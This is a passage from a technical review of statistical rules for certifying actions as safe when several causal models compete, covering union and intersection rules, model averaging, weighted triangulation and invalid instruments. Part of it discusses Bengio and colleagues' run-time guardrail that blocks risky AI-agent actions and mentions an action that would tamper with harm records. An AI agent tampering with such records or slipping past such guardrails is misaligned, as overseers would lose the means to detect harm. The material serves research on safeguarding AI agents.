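3. Each model makes this error with probability at most α/K, so the decision-maker acts with probability at most α.

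The corrected rule therefore rarely permits an action that is unsafe under every candidate. This argument does not involve the true effect θ. If an action is actually unsafe, the true model certifies it with probability at most α/K, but nothing limits how often the false models certify it.

In the running example, suppose that Z is a confounder, so that raising T lowers Y by 1. The mediator model's estimate has a mean of 2 and a standard error of 0.4. At level 0.025 it has to reach 0.78, which happens with probability 0.999. Stricter corrections barely help unless they are absurdly strict:

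| Number of models corrected for | Standard errors above zero required | Harmful action certified | With four times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1.64 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 2.58 | 99.2% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 3.29 | 95.6% | over 99.99% |
| 3.3 billion | 6.64 | 5% | 99.96% |

To hold the error rate to 5%, the analyst would have to require an estimate about 6.6 standard errors above zero. A Bonferroni correction would set that threshold for 3.3 billion models, but here there are only two. With four times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to about 11.6 standard errors. The threshold keeps rising with the sample size, so no fixed correction works. Because the two models are observationally equivalent, such a requirement would also block the action 95% of the time when Z is a mediator and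 the action is safe, so the rule would not be useful.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua note that dividing a test's threshold by the number of tests does not give the test a causal interpretation it lacked. An allowance for model error has to be in units of the outcome. If the analyst knows that a model overstates the effect by at most 3 units, they can subtract 3 from its lower bound. In the running example, where the estimates are −1 under the confounder model and 2 under the mediator model, this lowers the mediator model's bound from 1.34 to −1.66, the same as the confounder model's uncorrected bound.

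The same failure occurs with real data from Framingham. If an analyst applied the union rule to the three models of Yang and colleagues, with each test at one third of 5%, the rule would certify from the instrumental-variable model alone that smoking lowers average glucose by at least 31 units. The confidence intervals from the other two models lie entirely between −1.2 and 1.8. The instrumental-variable result would remain significant even after a correction for more than 70 million models, but as Yang and colleagues write, a test based on a false causal model may carry no information about the true effect.

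"At least one" is a more useful conclusion in other fields. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) considers whether one algorithm outperforms another on several datasets. Rejecting the hypothesis that it never does shows that it outperforms the other on at least one dataset. The test doesn't identify which, but the result is still a fact about a real dataset. Likewise, when Schultzberg and colleagues require at least one success metric to improve, each metric measures something Spotify wants. But among rival causal models, only the true model's ψ_k has to describe anything that would happen.

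Requiring more models to certify an action gives only limited extra protection. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency* (2021) studies partial conjunction tests, which test whether at least u out of K null hypotheses are false. The Bonferroni version requires the u-th smallest p-value to be at most α/(K − u + 1), which gives the corrected union rule for u = 1 and the intersection rule for u = K. If nine out of ten models certify an action, an analyst can conclude that it is safe under at least nine of them, but if only one of the ten is true, it may be the one that did not certify the action.

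### Certificates for opposite actions

The union rule can certify an action and its opposite from the same data. In the running example, lowering T by one unit changes Y by +1 under the confounder model and by −2 under the mediator model. If the estimated effects of raising T are −1 and 2, respectively, the corrected lower bounds are 1.22 for raising T under the mediator model and 0.22 for lowering T under the confounder model. Both bounds are above zero, so the rule permits both actions.

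At level 0.025, the confounder model certifies lowering T in about 70% of samples, and the mediator model almost always certifies raising it. The rule therefore permits both actions in about 70% of samples, whichever model is true, and in about 99.9% with four times as much data. When both are permitted, whether T is raised or lowered depends on which action someone proposes.

Contradictory certificates would be rare if the models shared one non-zero effect, because one of the two actions would be unsafe and the corrected rule would certify it at most 5% of the time. They therefore suggest that the models identify different effects. The analyst can also test directly whether the effects differ. In the running example, the estimates differ by 3. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the difference has a standard error of 0.4, so it is 7.5 standard errors from zero. *A Robustness Test for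 Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment* uses such comparisons to detect mistakes in a graph. If the graph is right, all its valid adjustment sets give the same effect, so a clear disagreement is evidence against the graph.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua describe two limits of the comparison. It does not identify which model is wrong, and it cannot detect a bias that all the models share, because a shared bias cancels out of every difference. For example, ten analyses that omit the same confounder can give nearly the same wrong answer.

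In the running example, with Z a confounder, refusing to act whenever the union rule certifies both an action and its opposite cuts the false certification rate from 99.9% to about 29%, which is still far above 5%. This change helps less when the harm is small. If the true effect of raising T were −0.1 instead of −1, the confounder model would certify lowering T in only about 4% of samples, so the modified rule would still permit raising T in about 96%.

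### CIVeX's α/K claim

In *CIVeX*, Rovai writes that an α/K correction "is required only for the disjunctive variant", meaning the any-graph variant, which CIVeX does not use. The correction is necessary for that variant, and it is sufficient if the graphs share one effect, but not in general.

The gap is in the appendix. Rovai's proof starts with one correct graph, whose lower bound exceeds θ with probability at most α, and then sums the error probabilities for K graphs. The sum limits harmful executions under the any-graph variant only if each of the K bounds exceeds the same θ with probability at most α/K. Rovai assumes only that the true graph is one of the K. In the running example, with Z a confounder, the mediator graph's bound would have to exceed θ = −1 in at most 2.5% of samples, but it does so in virtually all of them.

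The appendix is right for any set of graphs if a false execution "under" graph k means a certification when ψ_k is below zero. The error probabilities then add up to at most α. But this only limits mistakes about the ψ_k, and in the running example the harm occurs without any such mistake. The rule CIVeX actually uses is unaffected, because the true graph's bound is enough to protect it.

Rovai's database example can illustrate both cases. Suppose that in two graphs the numbers of queries and writes influence both the index and the delays, and the graphs differ only in whether queries influence writes or writes influence queries. Both graphs lead to the same regression, so there is only one test, and even the any-graph variant needs no correction. Now suppose that in one graph the number of writes is instead a result of adding the index. That graph leads to a different regression and possibly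 a different effect, and testing at α/K no longer limits the harm.

### When the union rule is worth its risk

The union rule limits the opposite mistake, refusing a safe action. Suppose an action is safe and the true model's test, at level α/K, would certify it with probability 1 − β. The union rule then refuses it with probability at most β, because it refuses only when every model's test, including the true model's, fails to certify the action. Similar reasoning shows that the intersection rule limits harmful actions, since it allows an action only when every model's test, including the true model's, certifies it. Neither argument requires knowing which model is true.

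If Z is a mediator in the running example, raising T improves Y by 2. The corrected union rule takes this action in 99.9% of samples, whereas the intersection rule takes it in about 2 samples out of 100,000. If Z is a confounder, the union rule worsens Y by 1 almost every time. Someone who thinks the mediator model is at least as likely as the confounder model may reasonably prefer the union rule's results, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. But the rule does not account for the models' probabilities or the sizes of the gain and loss, so it would act just as often if the possible loss were 100.

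One defensible use of this rule is for actions whose errors are small and reversible. If a decision-maker can raise T for one period and then undo it, a mistake loses 1 unit once, while a success gains 2 units in every later period. But the decision-maker has to notice the mistake. The noise in the equation for Y has a standard deviation of 3, so the decision-maker could not tell an effect of +2 from an effect of −1 by looking at one patient's change in health. They would have to treat a group of patients, preferably chosen at random, and compare them with others. This makes the action an experiment, which CIVeX permits only if the action is reversible and within its cost limit. That excludes deleting a database or causing an irreversible side effect.

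Relying on any one model's certificate can also be reasonable in exploratory screening, where a certificate only puts an action on a list for further study. If a randomised experiment on new data then tests each listed action at level α, an unsafe action passes with probability at most α, however the analyst chose the list. The analyst can therefore drop the Bonferroni correction when screening. This lists more actions, both safe and unsafe, but the bound for each unsafe action still holds. The experiment still exposes people to the actions, so screening suits cases in which a small trial is acceptable.

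*The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) recommends multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible versions of an analysis, for exploring how much the results vary. For researchers who also want to test hypotheses, it proposes e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true and therefore reach 20 in at most 5% of samples. Researchers can average the e-values from several models without knowing how the models' results depend on one another. A high average is evidence that at least one model's null hypothesis is false, which is the same limited conclusion that the corrected union rule supports.

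García Meixide and Ríos Insua distinguish exploration for a new study from confirmatory decisions, and warn against applying the guarantees for one to the other. In the running example, a screening list would usually include both raising T and lowering T. This is a good reason to run an experiment on T, but it doesn't justify raising or lowering T without one.

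## Weighing candidate models by the evidence

A single candidate model can be enough to block an action under the intersection rule, or to approve it under the union rule, even if the data nearly rule that model out. An intermediate rule makes each model's influence depend on the evidence for it. An implausible model should not be able to block an action by itself, and a plausible model should not be overridden merely because it is outnumbered.

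The usual measure of this evidence is the posterior probability. The decision-maker gives each model k a prior probability P(k) before seeing the data D, multiplies it by the likelihood P(D | k), which is the probability of the data under that model, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(k | D) = P(k) P(D | k) / Σ_j P(j) P(D | j)

### Averaging over the models

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by its posterior probability. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, applies it to an agency deciding whether to expand a job training programme. People who took the training have better jobs, but this may be because people with good prospects seek out training, in which case expanding the programme would achieve nothing. Suppose the probability that training helps is 60%. An agency that picked the more probable explanation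 would count the full benefit that expansion would bring if training helps. With model averaging, it should count 60% of that benefit and expand the programme if this exceeds the cost.

Kaptein proves that averaging over the candidate models gives the lowest expected loss if the analyst's prior matches the process that determines which model is true. This requires averaging the losses, not the recommended actions. In a supposed failure of averaging that Kaptein describes, two equally probable models imply effects of opposite sign, only a large effect counts as success, and averaging leads to an action near zero that fails under both models. But an action that fails under both cannot minimise the expected loss if another action succeeds under at least one, so the example only counts against averaging the actions.

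In the running example, the effect of raising T is −1 under the confounder model and +2 under the mediator model. If the two models are equally probable, the average effect is +0.5, so a decision-maker who goes by the average raises T. If Z is a confounder, this rule takes the harmful action in about 93% of samples, and in nearly all samples when there is more data. Averaging is reasonable for someone who would accept an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1, but it does not limit the false certification rate.

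*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* gives the total variance of the effect as the average variance within the models plus the variance of the effect between them. In the running example, where the standard error is 0.4, this is 0.16 + 2.25 = 2.41. Four times as much data would reduce the first term to 0.04 but leave the second at 2.25.

### The committee and its correct minority

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek a guardrail for AI systems that estimates the risk of each proposed action at run time and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The true probability of harm is unknown because the true model is unknown, so they derive upper bounds on it, a guarantee that averaging does not provide.

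Suppose a committee of wise people hold different theories that all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability that an action causes harm, a correct member in the minority may have little effect on the result. For example, if the correct member of a committee of ten puts this probability at 90% and the other nine put it at 1%, the average is 9.9%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would permit the action.

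Using the highest estimate avoids this, because the correct member's estimate cannot exceed it. This is the intersection rule applied to probabilities of harm. But a member with an absurd theory could block every action, so Bengio and colleagues also consider how plausible each theory is.

Their theories are more specific than the candidate models in the running example, because each theory fixes every coefficient. A graph with unknown coefficients becomes many theories, and its prior probability is divided among them. The posterior then includes uncertainty about the coefficients, which needs no separate confidence bound.

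### A cautious but plausible model

Let h_k be the probability that the action causes harm if model k is true, and let P(k | D) be the model's posterior probability given the data D. For independent observations from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues select the model with the largest product P(k | D) h_k. They call this model cautious but plausible because a large product requires both a high probability of harm and a high posterior. The guardrail then uses this model's h_k as its estimate of the risk.

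In the committee of ten, each member has a posterior of 0.1. Multiplying each posterior by that member's probability of harm gives 0.09 for the correct member and 0.001 for each of the others, so the guardrail uses the correct member's 90% and blocks the action.

With enough data, the chosen model's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. Call the chosen model m.

1. If the models all predict different distributions and the true one has a positive prior, its posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate. After some number of observations it exceeds every other posterior.
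2. From then on, P(k* | D) h_m ≥ P(m | D) h_m.
3. Model m has the largest product, so P(m | D) h_m ≥ P(k* | D) h_k*.
4. Together these give P(k* | D) h_m ≥ P(k* | D) h_k*, and dividing by P(k* | D) gives h_m ≥ h_k*.

The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. With too few, the guardrail can choose the wrong model. Suppose the true model has a posterior of 0.01 and an h of 90%, while its only rival has a posterior of 0.99 and an h of 1%. The products of posterior and h are 0.009 and 0.0099, so the guardrail uses the rival's 1% and permits an action that will probably cause harm.

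### Bounds for dependent data

An agent that chooses its own actions also affects what it observes next, so its observations are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The true model's posterior may then never approach 1. Bengio and colleagues show that it is nevertheless unlikely to fall very far:

1. When a new observation z arrives, the true model's posterior changes by a factor of P(z | k*) / P(z). Both probabilities take the earlier data into account, and P(z) is the average of all the models' predictions, weighted by their posteriors.
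2. The inverse of the posterior, 1 / P(k* | D), therefore changes by a factor of P(z) / P(z | k*).
3. Since z comes from the true model, the average of this factor is the sum of P(z | k*) × P(z) / P(z | k*) over the possible observations, which is at most 1. The inverse posterior therefore does not rise on average.
4. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. This result is known as Ville's inequality.
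5. The inverse posterior starts at 1 / P(k*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior therefore never falls below δ P(k*).

If the true model has a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, then with probability at least 95% its posterior never falls below 0.005.

This leads to two bounds on the true probability of harm. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all proposed actions at once. One bound keeps every model:

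h_k* ≤ max_k [ P(k | D) h_k / (δ P(k*)) ]

The bound holds because the true model's own term is at least h_k* whenever its posterior is at least δ P(k*). But the bound is often too loose to be useful. With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula divides each product of posterior and h by 0.005, so a model with a posterior of 0.5 and an h of 1% already gives a bound of 100%. To get below 10%, the same model would need an h below 0.1%.

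The other bound keeps only sufficiently plausible models and takes the highest probability of harm among them:

h_k* ≤ max h_k over the plausible models

To find the plausible models, the analyst ranks all models by posterior and chooses a cut-off λ. A model is plausible if its posterior is at least λ times the combined posterior of itself and all the models ranked above it. That combined posterior is never more than 1, so every model with a posterior of at least λ stays in. If λ < δ P(k*), where P(k*) is the true model's prior, the true model therefore stays in with probability at least 1 − δ. With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, λ must be below 0.005.

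This is the intersection rule with implausible models excluded. A counterpart in decision theory is maxmin expected utility, which also judges actions by the worst case over a set of models. Suppose λ = 0.004 and three models have posteriors of 0.9, 0.098 and 0.002. The rule ignores the model at 0.002, but the model at 0.098 can still rule out an action on its own, even though the model at 0.9 is about nine times as probable.

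The analyst does not know which model is true, so they must set λ according to the smallest prior among the models they want to protect from being wrongly discarded. With K equally probable models, λ must be below δ/K. This resembles a Bonferroni correction, except that it limits the probability of discarding the true model instead of the probability of a false positive.

### The exploding bandit

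Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, each described by ten random binary features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The agent receives this reward plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and updates its probabilities for the 1,024 possible lists. It tends to choose options with high expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a set level, an explosion ends the game, so the options the agent favors are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 rounds and ends early if the guardrail rejects every option.

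They compared four guardrails over 10,000 games, each with several limits on the probability of an explosion:

- One used the true hidden list, which a real guardrail could not know.
- One used the average probability of harm over the posterior.
- One used the cautious but plausible model, although the observations were not independent.
- One used the highest probability of harm among the plausible models, with various cut-offs λ.

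The guardrail with the true list nearly eliminated explosions when the limit was low enough. A limit of 10% was too high even for this guardrail, because a 10% risk in each round gives a 93% risk of at least one explosion over 25 rounds. Averaging also eliminated explosions at low limits, but it led to frequent explosions at higher ones and generally earned less than the guardrail with the true list.

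The results for the plausible models depended strongly on λ. With λ near 1, the guardrail rejected few options and explosions were frequent. With λ near 0, it rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail that used the cautious but plausible model was about as strict as the one with a low λ.

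A separate test measured how often the highest explosion probability among the plausible models was at least as high as the true one. This happened more often than the theorem guarantees, especially for large λ. But for options with a true explosion risk of 50%, a large λ usually underestimated the risk. The high overall rate came from safer options, where overestimating the risk matters less.

The game suits averaging unusually well because it draws the hidden list uniformly at random and the agent's prior is also uniform, so Kaptein's condition holds. The experiment therefore does not show how the guardrails compare when the prior is poor, which is when a correct minority most needs protection. It does show that a 95% guarantee would make the guardrail reject almost everything, because each list has a prior of 1/1,024 and λ would have to be below about 0.00005.

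*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, returns to the averaged posterior. It proposes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much. The paper claims safety only relative to the posterior, and leaves open whether the posterior captures the real hazards.

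### Weighted triangulation

Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate the effect by averaging the model-specific effects, with weights based on a test of each model's assumptions. The test for model k uses a quantity β_k that can be estimated from the data. Under certain background assumptions, β_k = 0 implies that the model identifies the true effect.

For example, suppose a variable W influences the treatment T and the analyst is unsure which covariates to adjust for. For the kth set of covariates, β_k measures the association between W and the outcome Y among records with the same treatment and covariate values. Holding T fixed blocks the path from W through T to Y. But if T and Y still have a common cause outside the set, holding T fixed makes W and that cause dependent, so W remains associated with Y. If no association remains, the set is valid, provided that W and all the covariates precede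 the treatment and that faithfulness holds, meaning the data contain no independences except those the graph implies.

The weights and the combined effect are

w_k = exp(−β_k² / a²) / Σ_j exp(−β_j² / a²)

ψ = Σ_k w_k ψ_k

where the kernel width a determines how quickly a model's weight falls as β_k moves away from zero. Correct models add no error to ψ, because ψ_k = θ for each of them. The error is therefore at most the total weight of the wrong models times the largest bias of any model:

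|ψ − θ| ≤ max_k |ψ_k − θ| / (1 + R)

Here R is the total weight of the correct models divided by the total weight of the wrong ones. Suppose at least one model is correct and testable, so its β_k is zero, and let ε be the smallest |β_k| among the wrong models. Then R is at least exp(ε²/a²) divided by the number of wrong models.

Bhattacharya and colleagues' example has a = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and two wrong models. Then R is at least e⁴/2 ≈ 27.3, so the bound divides the largest bias by at least about 28 (they round this to 30). If the most biased model were wrong by 3 units, the combined effect would be wrong by at most 0.11. An analyst who was sure of that 3-unit limit could subtract 0.11 from the lower confidence bound before comparing it with the safety threshold.

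The result is sensitive to how clearly the tests separate the models. If ε were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the bound would be the largest bias divided by only about 2.4. Reducing a would help, but the analyst has only estimates of the β_k, and if a is too small, nearly all the weight goes to whichever model happens to have the estimate closest to zero. Bhattacharya and colleagues use a = n^(−1/3) for n records, which gives 0.1 for 1,000 records.

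The method can work even when most of the models are wrong. In simulations with three adjustment sets, only one of which was valid, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time with 5,000 records. In simulations with backdoor, front-door and instrumental-variable models, where only the front-door model was correct, the intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time.

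An application to the Framingham Heart Study shows what can go wrong when more than one model passes the tests. The question was how much high blood glucose raises the probability of coronary heart disease.

| Model | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Estimated β_k | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.086 | 0.048 to 0.115 | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| Front-door | 0.011 | 0.006 to 0.016 | −0.02 | 0.55 |
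| Instrumental variable | −3.12 | −14.7 to 11.09 | −0.41 | about 0 |
| Weighted combination | 0.044 | 0.026 to 0.062 | | |

The method rightly ignores the instrumental-variable estimate, which is impossible because it implies that a probability falls by more than 1. But the intervals of the other two models do not overlap, and the combined interval contains neither model's estimate. Suppose safety required that high glucose raise the probability of heart disease by no more than 0.07. The combined interval would satisfy this condition, even though the backdoor model, which has 45% of the weight, puts the effect at 0.086. The combined estimate of 0.044 may be a sensible compromise for an analyst who wants an estimate, but using the combined result to certify safety repeats the problem of the outvoted committee member, because averaging overrides a model whose estimate violates the condition.

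### When no model is both correct and testable

If no candidate is both correct and testable, the bias bound fails and the combined effect may not approach the true effect, however small a is. Bhattacharya and colleagues say this is easy to notice because all the terms exp(−β_k²/a²) are then close to zero, so the estimate often diverges when the computer divides by their sum.

That warning is not reliable. The weights add up to 1, so the exact value of ψ always lies between the smallest and largest ψ_k, and a numerically stable calculation, such as the one Bhattacharya and colleagues use, will return an ordinary-looking number. Suppose three wrong models have β values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, with a = 0.1. All three fail their tests badly, yet the model at 0.3 receives more than 99.99% of the weight. The analyst has to look at the β values to see the problem.

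A correct model can also lose its weight because nobody can test it. Bhattacharya and colleagues allow β_k to differ from zero for a correct model whose assumptions leave no testable trace in the data. If a wrong model then has a β close to zero by coincidence, it takes over the average. (Discarding models outright because they fail tests on the same data raises further problems.)

### Models that the data cannot separate

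Posterior weights work well when the models make different predictions about the data. Suppose the running example had a third candidate with no link between T and Z. The correlation of 0.71 between T and Z in 113 records would typically reduce that candidate's odds by a factor of about 10¹⁷, so the candidate could no longer block an action.

The confounder and mediator models are different, because they are observationally equivalent. Every data set has the same likelihood under both, so the likelihoods cancel when one posterior is divided by the other:

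P(confounder | D) / P(mediator | D) = P(confounder) / P(mediator)

Bengio and colleagues' own analysis gives the same result. For independent data, the logarithm of the true model's odds against a rival grows on average by a fixed amount per observation, which measures how much their predictions differ. This amount is zero for equivalent models, so the decision depends on the prior. The following table shows this for the case in which the data have already determined the effects to be −1 and +2.

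| Prior probability of the confounder model | Average effect | Act if the average effect is at least 0 | Act if the average probability of harm is at most 5% | Act if every plausible model certifies (λ = 0.004) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 1.91 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30% | 1.10 | Yes | No | No |
| 90% | −0.70 | No | No | No |

More passive data cannot move a decision-maker from one row to another. The guarantee for the plausible set still holds, because its proof does not require the models to make different predictions. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.004, the guarantee covers any true model with a prior above 0.08, and in this example such a model always stays in the set and can still veto an action. The confounder model can drop out of the set only if the decision-maker gave it a tiny prior.

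The guarantee for the cautious but plausible model does require the models to make different predictions, and it can fail permanently if they don't. In the earlier example with posteriors of 0.01 and 0.99, the guardrail permitted a harmful action because it had too little data. If those two models are equivalent and the numbers are their priors, the guardrail will permit that action however much data arrives.

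Bengio and colleagues describe such a pair, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when a system records harm. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so their odds stay at the prior odds. Their predictions differ for an action that would tamper with the records, so a guardrail needs to keep both theories.

Triangulation cannot separate equivalent models either. Each β_k depends only on the distribution of the data, which is the same whether Z is a confounder or a mediator, so the combined effect is the same in both cases. Any single number differs from −1 or +2 by at least 1.5, so the combined effect must be wrong by at least that much in one of the two cases. The test based on W does not resolve this, because it assumes that all the covariates precede the treatment, which is in dispute for Z.

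### How a prior can look like evidence

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* warns that using separate priors for each model's coefficients can make the posterior favor one equivalent model over another for reasons unrelated to causal direction. In the running example, suppose an analyst gives both models a prior probability of 50%. In each model, the slope between T and Z has a standard normal prior, and the two variances have exponential priors with mean 1. Although both models get the same priors, the posterior probability of the mediator model tends to about 69% as data accumulate. If the analyst measures Z in units twice as large and keeps the same priors, it tends to about 36%.

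Analysts can avoid this by choosing priors that imply the same distribution for the data under both models. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) finds that, with such priors, the posterior probability of each of two equivalent graphs tends to 1/2.

Giving every graph the same probability can make some arrow directions more probable than others. For example, if the three equivalent graphs X → Y → W, X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W each have probability 1/3, the arrow from Y to W has probability 2/3, while the arrow from X to Y has probability 1/3. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) notes that posterior probabilities can favour the directions that appear in more graphs even when the likelihood gives no support for them.

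Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2022), in *Uncertain identification*, suggest using the prior more openly by reporting the smallest value that a conclusion requires, instead of defending one value. In a standard model of monetary policy, they find that concluding that output falls after a policy shock requires a prior above 0.28 for the assumption that prices do not react immediately. In the running example, a decision-maker who goes by the average effect must give the mediator model a prior of at least 1/3, while one who wants the probability of harm to be at most 5% must give it at least 95%. People who disagree about the prior can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

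### Experiments and background knowledge

Defenders of weighting can reply that the decision-maker can also run a trial that sets T at random. The two models then make different predictions for Z, so the posterior can move quickly. Suppose the trial varies T as much as the records do, and each model starts with a probability of 50%. If Z is a mediator, about 16 randomised observations are typically enough to bring the confounder model's probability below the cut-off of 0.004. If Z is a confounder, about nine are enough to do the same to the mediator model.

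However, the trial itself has to be acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues want guarantees that do not depend on potentially harmful exploration. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes methods for choosing the most informative experiments within a budget, which can at least keep such trials small.

Background knowledge can also distinguish between candidate models without a trial. If clinic records show that doctors measured kidney function before they chose the dose, that measurement cannot be a result of the dose, so the mediator model can have a prior of zero. Assumptions about the form of the equations can also help. Kaptein's simulations add the assumption that the variance of the noise depends on the cause to those already mentioned.

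Knowledge used to exclude a model must be correct, because under Bayes' rule a model with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the later evidence. If the doctors had adjusted the dose after a first measurement and recorded only a later one, the analyst would have excluded the true model.

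## Whether the true model is among the candidates

The intersection rule's guarantee no longer holds if the true model is missing from the list, however strict the tests for the listed models are. An analyst who cannot name every plausible graph can build the list from an assumption weaker than a full graph, use the data to eliminate models from a very large class, or compare data from settings that differ in known ways.

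### Assuming that enough instruments are valid

An instrument is a variable that influences the treatment T, affects the outcome Y only through T, and shares no hidden cause with Y. Researchers use instruments when T and Y may have a hidden common cause. If an instrument raises T by 0.5 units and Y by 1 unit, the effect of T on Y must be 1/0.5 = 2. But if the instrument also raises Y directly by 0.5 units, it is invalid, and the same calculation gives 1.5/0.5 = 3. This problem is common in medical research, where genetic variants are often used as instruments and many variants have several biological functions.

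Kang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments*, do not require the analyst to know which instruments are valid. They assume only an upper limit on the number of invalid ones, and that at least one is valid. Suppose there are ten instruments, of which at most four are invalid. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. List every set of four instruments. There are 210 such sets.
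2. For each set, treat its four members as invalid by adjusting for them, and use the other six to compute a 95% confidence interval for the effect.
3. Take the union of the 210 intervals.

This union contains the true effect with probability at least 95%. At least one of the 210 sets includes every invalid instrument, so the six instruments outside it are all valid. The interval from those six contains the true effect 95% of the time, and the union contains that interval. If fewer than four instruments are invalid, the set also includes some valid ones. Adjusting for a valid instrument discards information but causes no bias, so the analyst doesn't need to check sets of fewer than four.

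Certifying an action when the whole union lies at or above τ is the same as applying the intersection rule to 210 candidate models. The limit on invalid instruments ensures that at least one of these models is correct, so the rule needs no Bonferroni correction. Without the correction, each lower bound is about 1.6 standard errors below its estimate. With it, each would be about 3.5 below.

Kang and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 people and ten strong instruments. The standard interval, which relies on all ten instruments, contained the true effect in 94.3% of data sets when every instrument was valid and in none when even one was invalid. The union contained the true effect in at least 99% of data sets with up to three invalid instruments and in 94.2% with four.

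However, the unions were long. With four invalid instruments, their median length was 1.88, compared with 0.14 for the interval of an analyst who knew which instruments were valid. Much of this excess comes from sets that miss an invalid instrument, because their intervals have the wrong centre. Kang and colleagues therefore screen each set with the Sargan test, a specification test of whether the remaining instruments all imply the same effect, and drop the set if it fails. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the analyst can run the test at the 1% level and compute the intervals at the 4% level.

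If a set includes every invalid instrument, the screened union can miss the true effect only if the test wrongly drops that set (probability at most 1%) or the set's interval misses the effect (probability at most 4%). Keeping a wrong set only makes the union longer.

Screening cut the union's median length from 1.88 to 0.16, and the union still contained the true effect in 93.9% of data sets. Screening works well here because each set leaves six instruments, at least two of which are valid. If all six imply the same effect, it must be the true one. The violations in the simulation were also large, with each invalid instrument directly adding a full unit to the outcome. Smaller violations would pass the screening test more often and lengthen the union. Screening requires at least two remaining instruments because it tests whether they imply the same effect.

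An analyst who is unsure of the limit can raise it step by step and report when the conclusion changes. Kang and colleagues did this when testing whether LDL cholesterol raises the risk of cardiovascular disease, using ten genetic variants and data from 2,982 people in the Framingham Heart Study. Only one of their five versions of the interval excluded zero when they assumed all ten variants were valid, and none did once they allowed for one invalid variant.

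Another test in the same paper gave a stronger result, rejecting the hypothesis that cholesterol has no effect if at least four of the ten variants are valid. If cholesterol has no effect and the variants are independent of one another, a valid variant is uncorrelated with disease, so correlations for all ten variants are evidence of an effect. Like the product test of Yang and colleagues, this test detects an effect without showing its direction, so it cannot certify safety.

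Stronger assumptions can replace the union with a single answer. *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the majority rule, which assumes that more than half of the instruments are valid. Only one effect can be compatible with this assumption, because any two majorities share at least one instrument, and that instrument can't imply two different effects. The weaker plurality rule assumes that the valid instruments form the largest group of instruments implying the same effect, for example four out of ten when no other group has more than three.

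Data can refute the majority rule, because if it holds, more than half of the instruments should imply the same effect. But finding such a group does not prove the rule, since six invalid instruments with the same bias would also form one. The review also warns that these methods can give wrong conclusions if the outcome does not follow the assumed linear model, an error that having mostly valid instruments does not prevent.

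### Why a single learned graph is not enough

Without suitable instruments, analysts often run a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for a graph that fits the data. They then compute a confidence interval as if they had known the graph in advance. Such intervals contain the true effect less often than their nominal level implies, partly because analysts use the same data to choose the graph and to estimate the effect.

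Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with completely unrelated variables in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*. Ten such variables form 45 pairs, so about two pairs will have a correlation that is significant at the 5% level by chance. If an algorithm links exactly those pairs, the usual 95% interval for each link excludes zero, although every true effect is zero. Real algorithms are less crude, but in their simulations with ten unrelated variables, the error rate was above the intended 5% even with 10,000 records.

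Choosing the graph on one half of the data and estimating the effect on the other half removes this problem, but the graph may still be wrong. In the earlier example, the variable W influences T and is correlated with Z only if Z is a mediator. Reversing the signs in the equation for Y gives Y = T − 3Z + noise. Raising T by one unit then changes Y by +1 if Z is a confounder and by −2 if Z is a mediator.

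Suppose Z is a mediator and its correlation with W is 0.1. With 113 records, a test at the 5% level detects this correlation about 18% of the time. An algorithm that treats "not significant" as "independent" therefore chooses the confounder model in about 82% of samples. Under that model, the analyst certifies the action as safe about 80% of the time, and so takes a harmful action in about two thirds of all samples. Estimating the effect on a fresh sample of 113 records would not change this rate.

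### One correction for the selection step

The remedy is to keep every model that the data do not reject, and to act only if the action is certified as safe under all of them. In this example, the confounder model implies that W and Z are independent, and the mediator model implies that they are independent given T. The analyst tests both implications and drops a model only if its test fails. With such a weak correlation, both models usually remain, and the analyst does not act because the action is not certified as safe under the mediator model.

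Suppose each screening test runs at level α_s and each lower bound has error probability α_t. If the action is unsafe, the analyst can take it only if the screening test drops the true model or the true model's lower bound exceeds θ. Therefore

P(false certification) ≤ P(true model dropped) + P(true model's bound exceeds θ) ≤ α_s + α_t.

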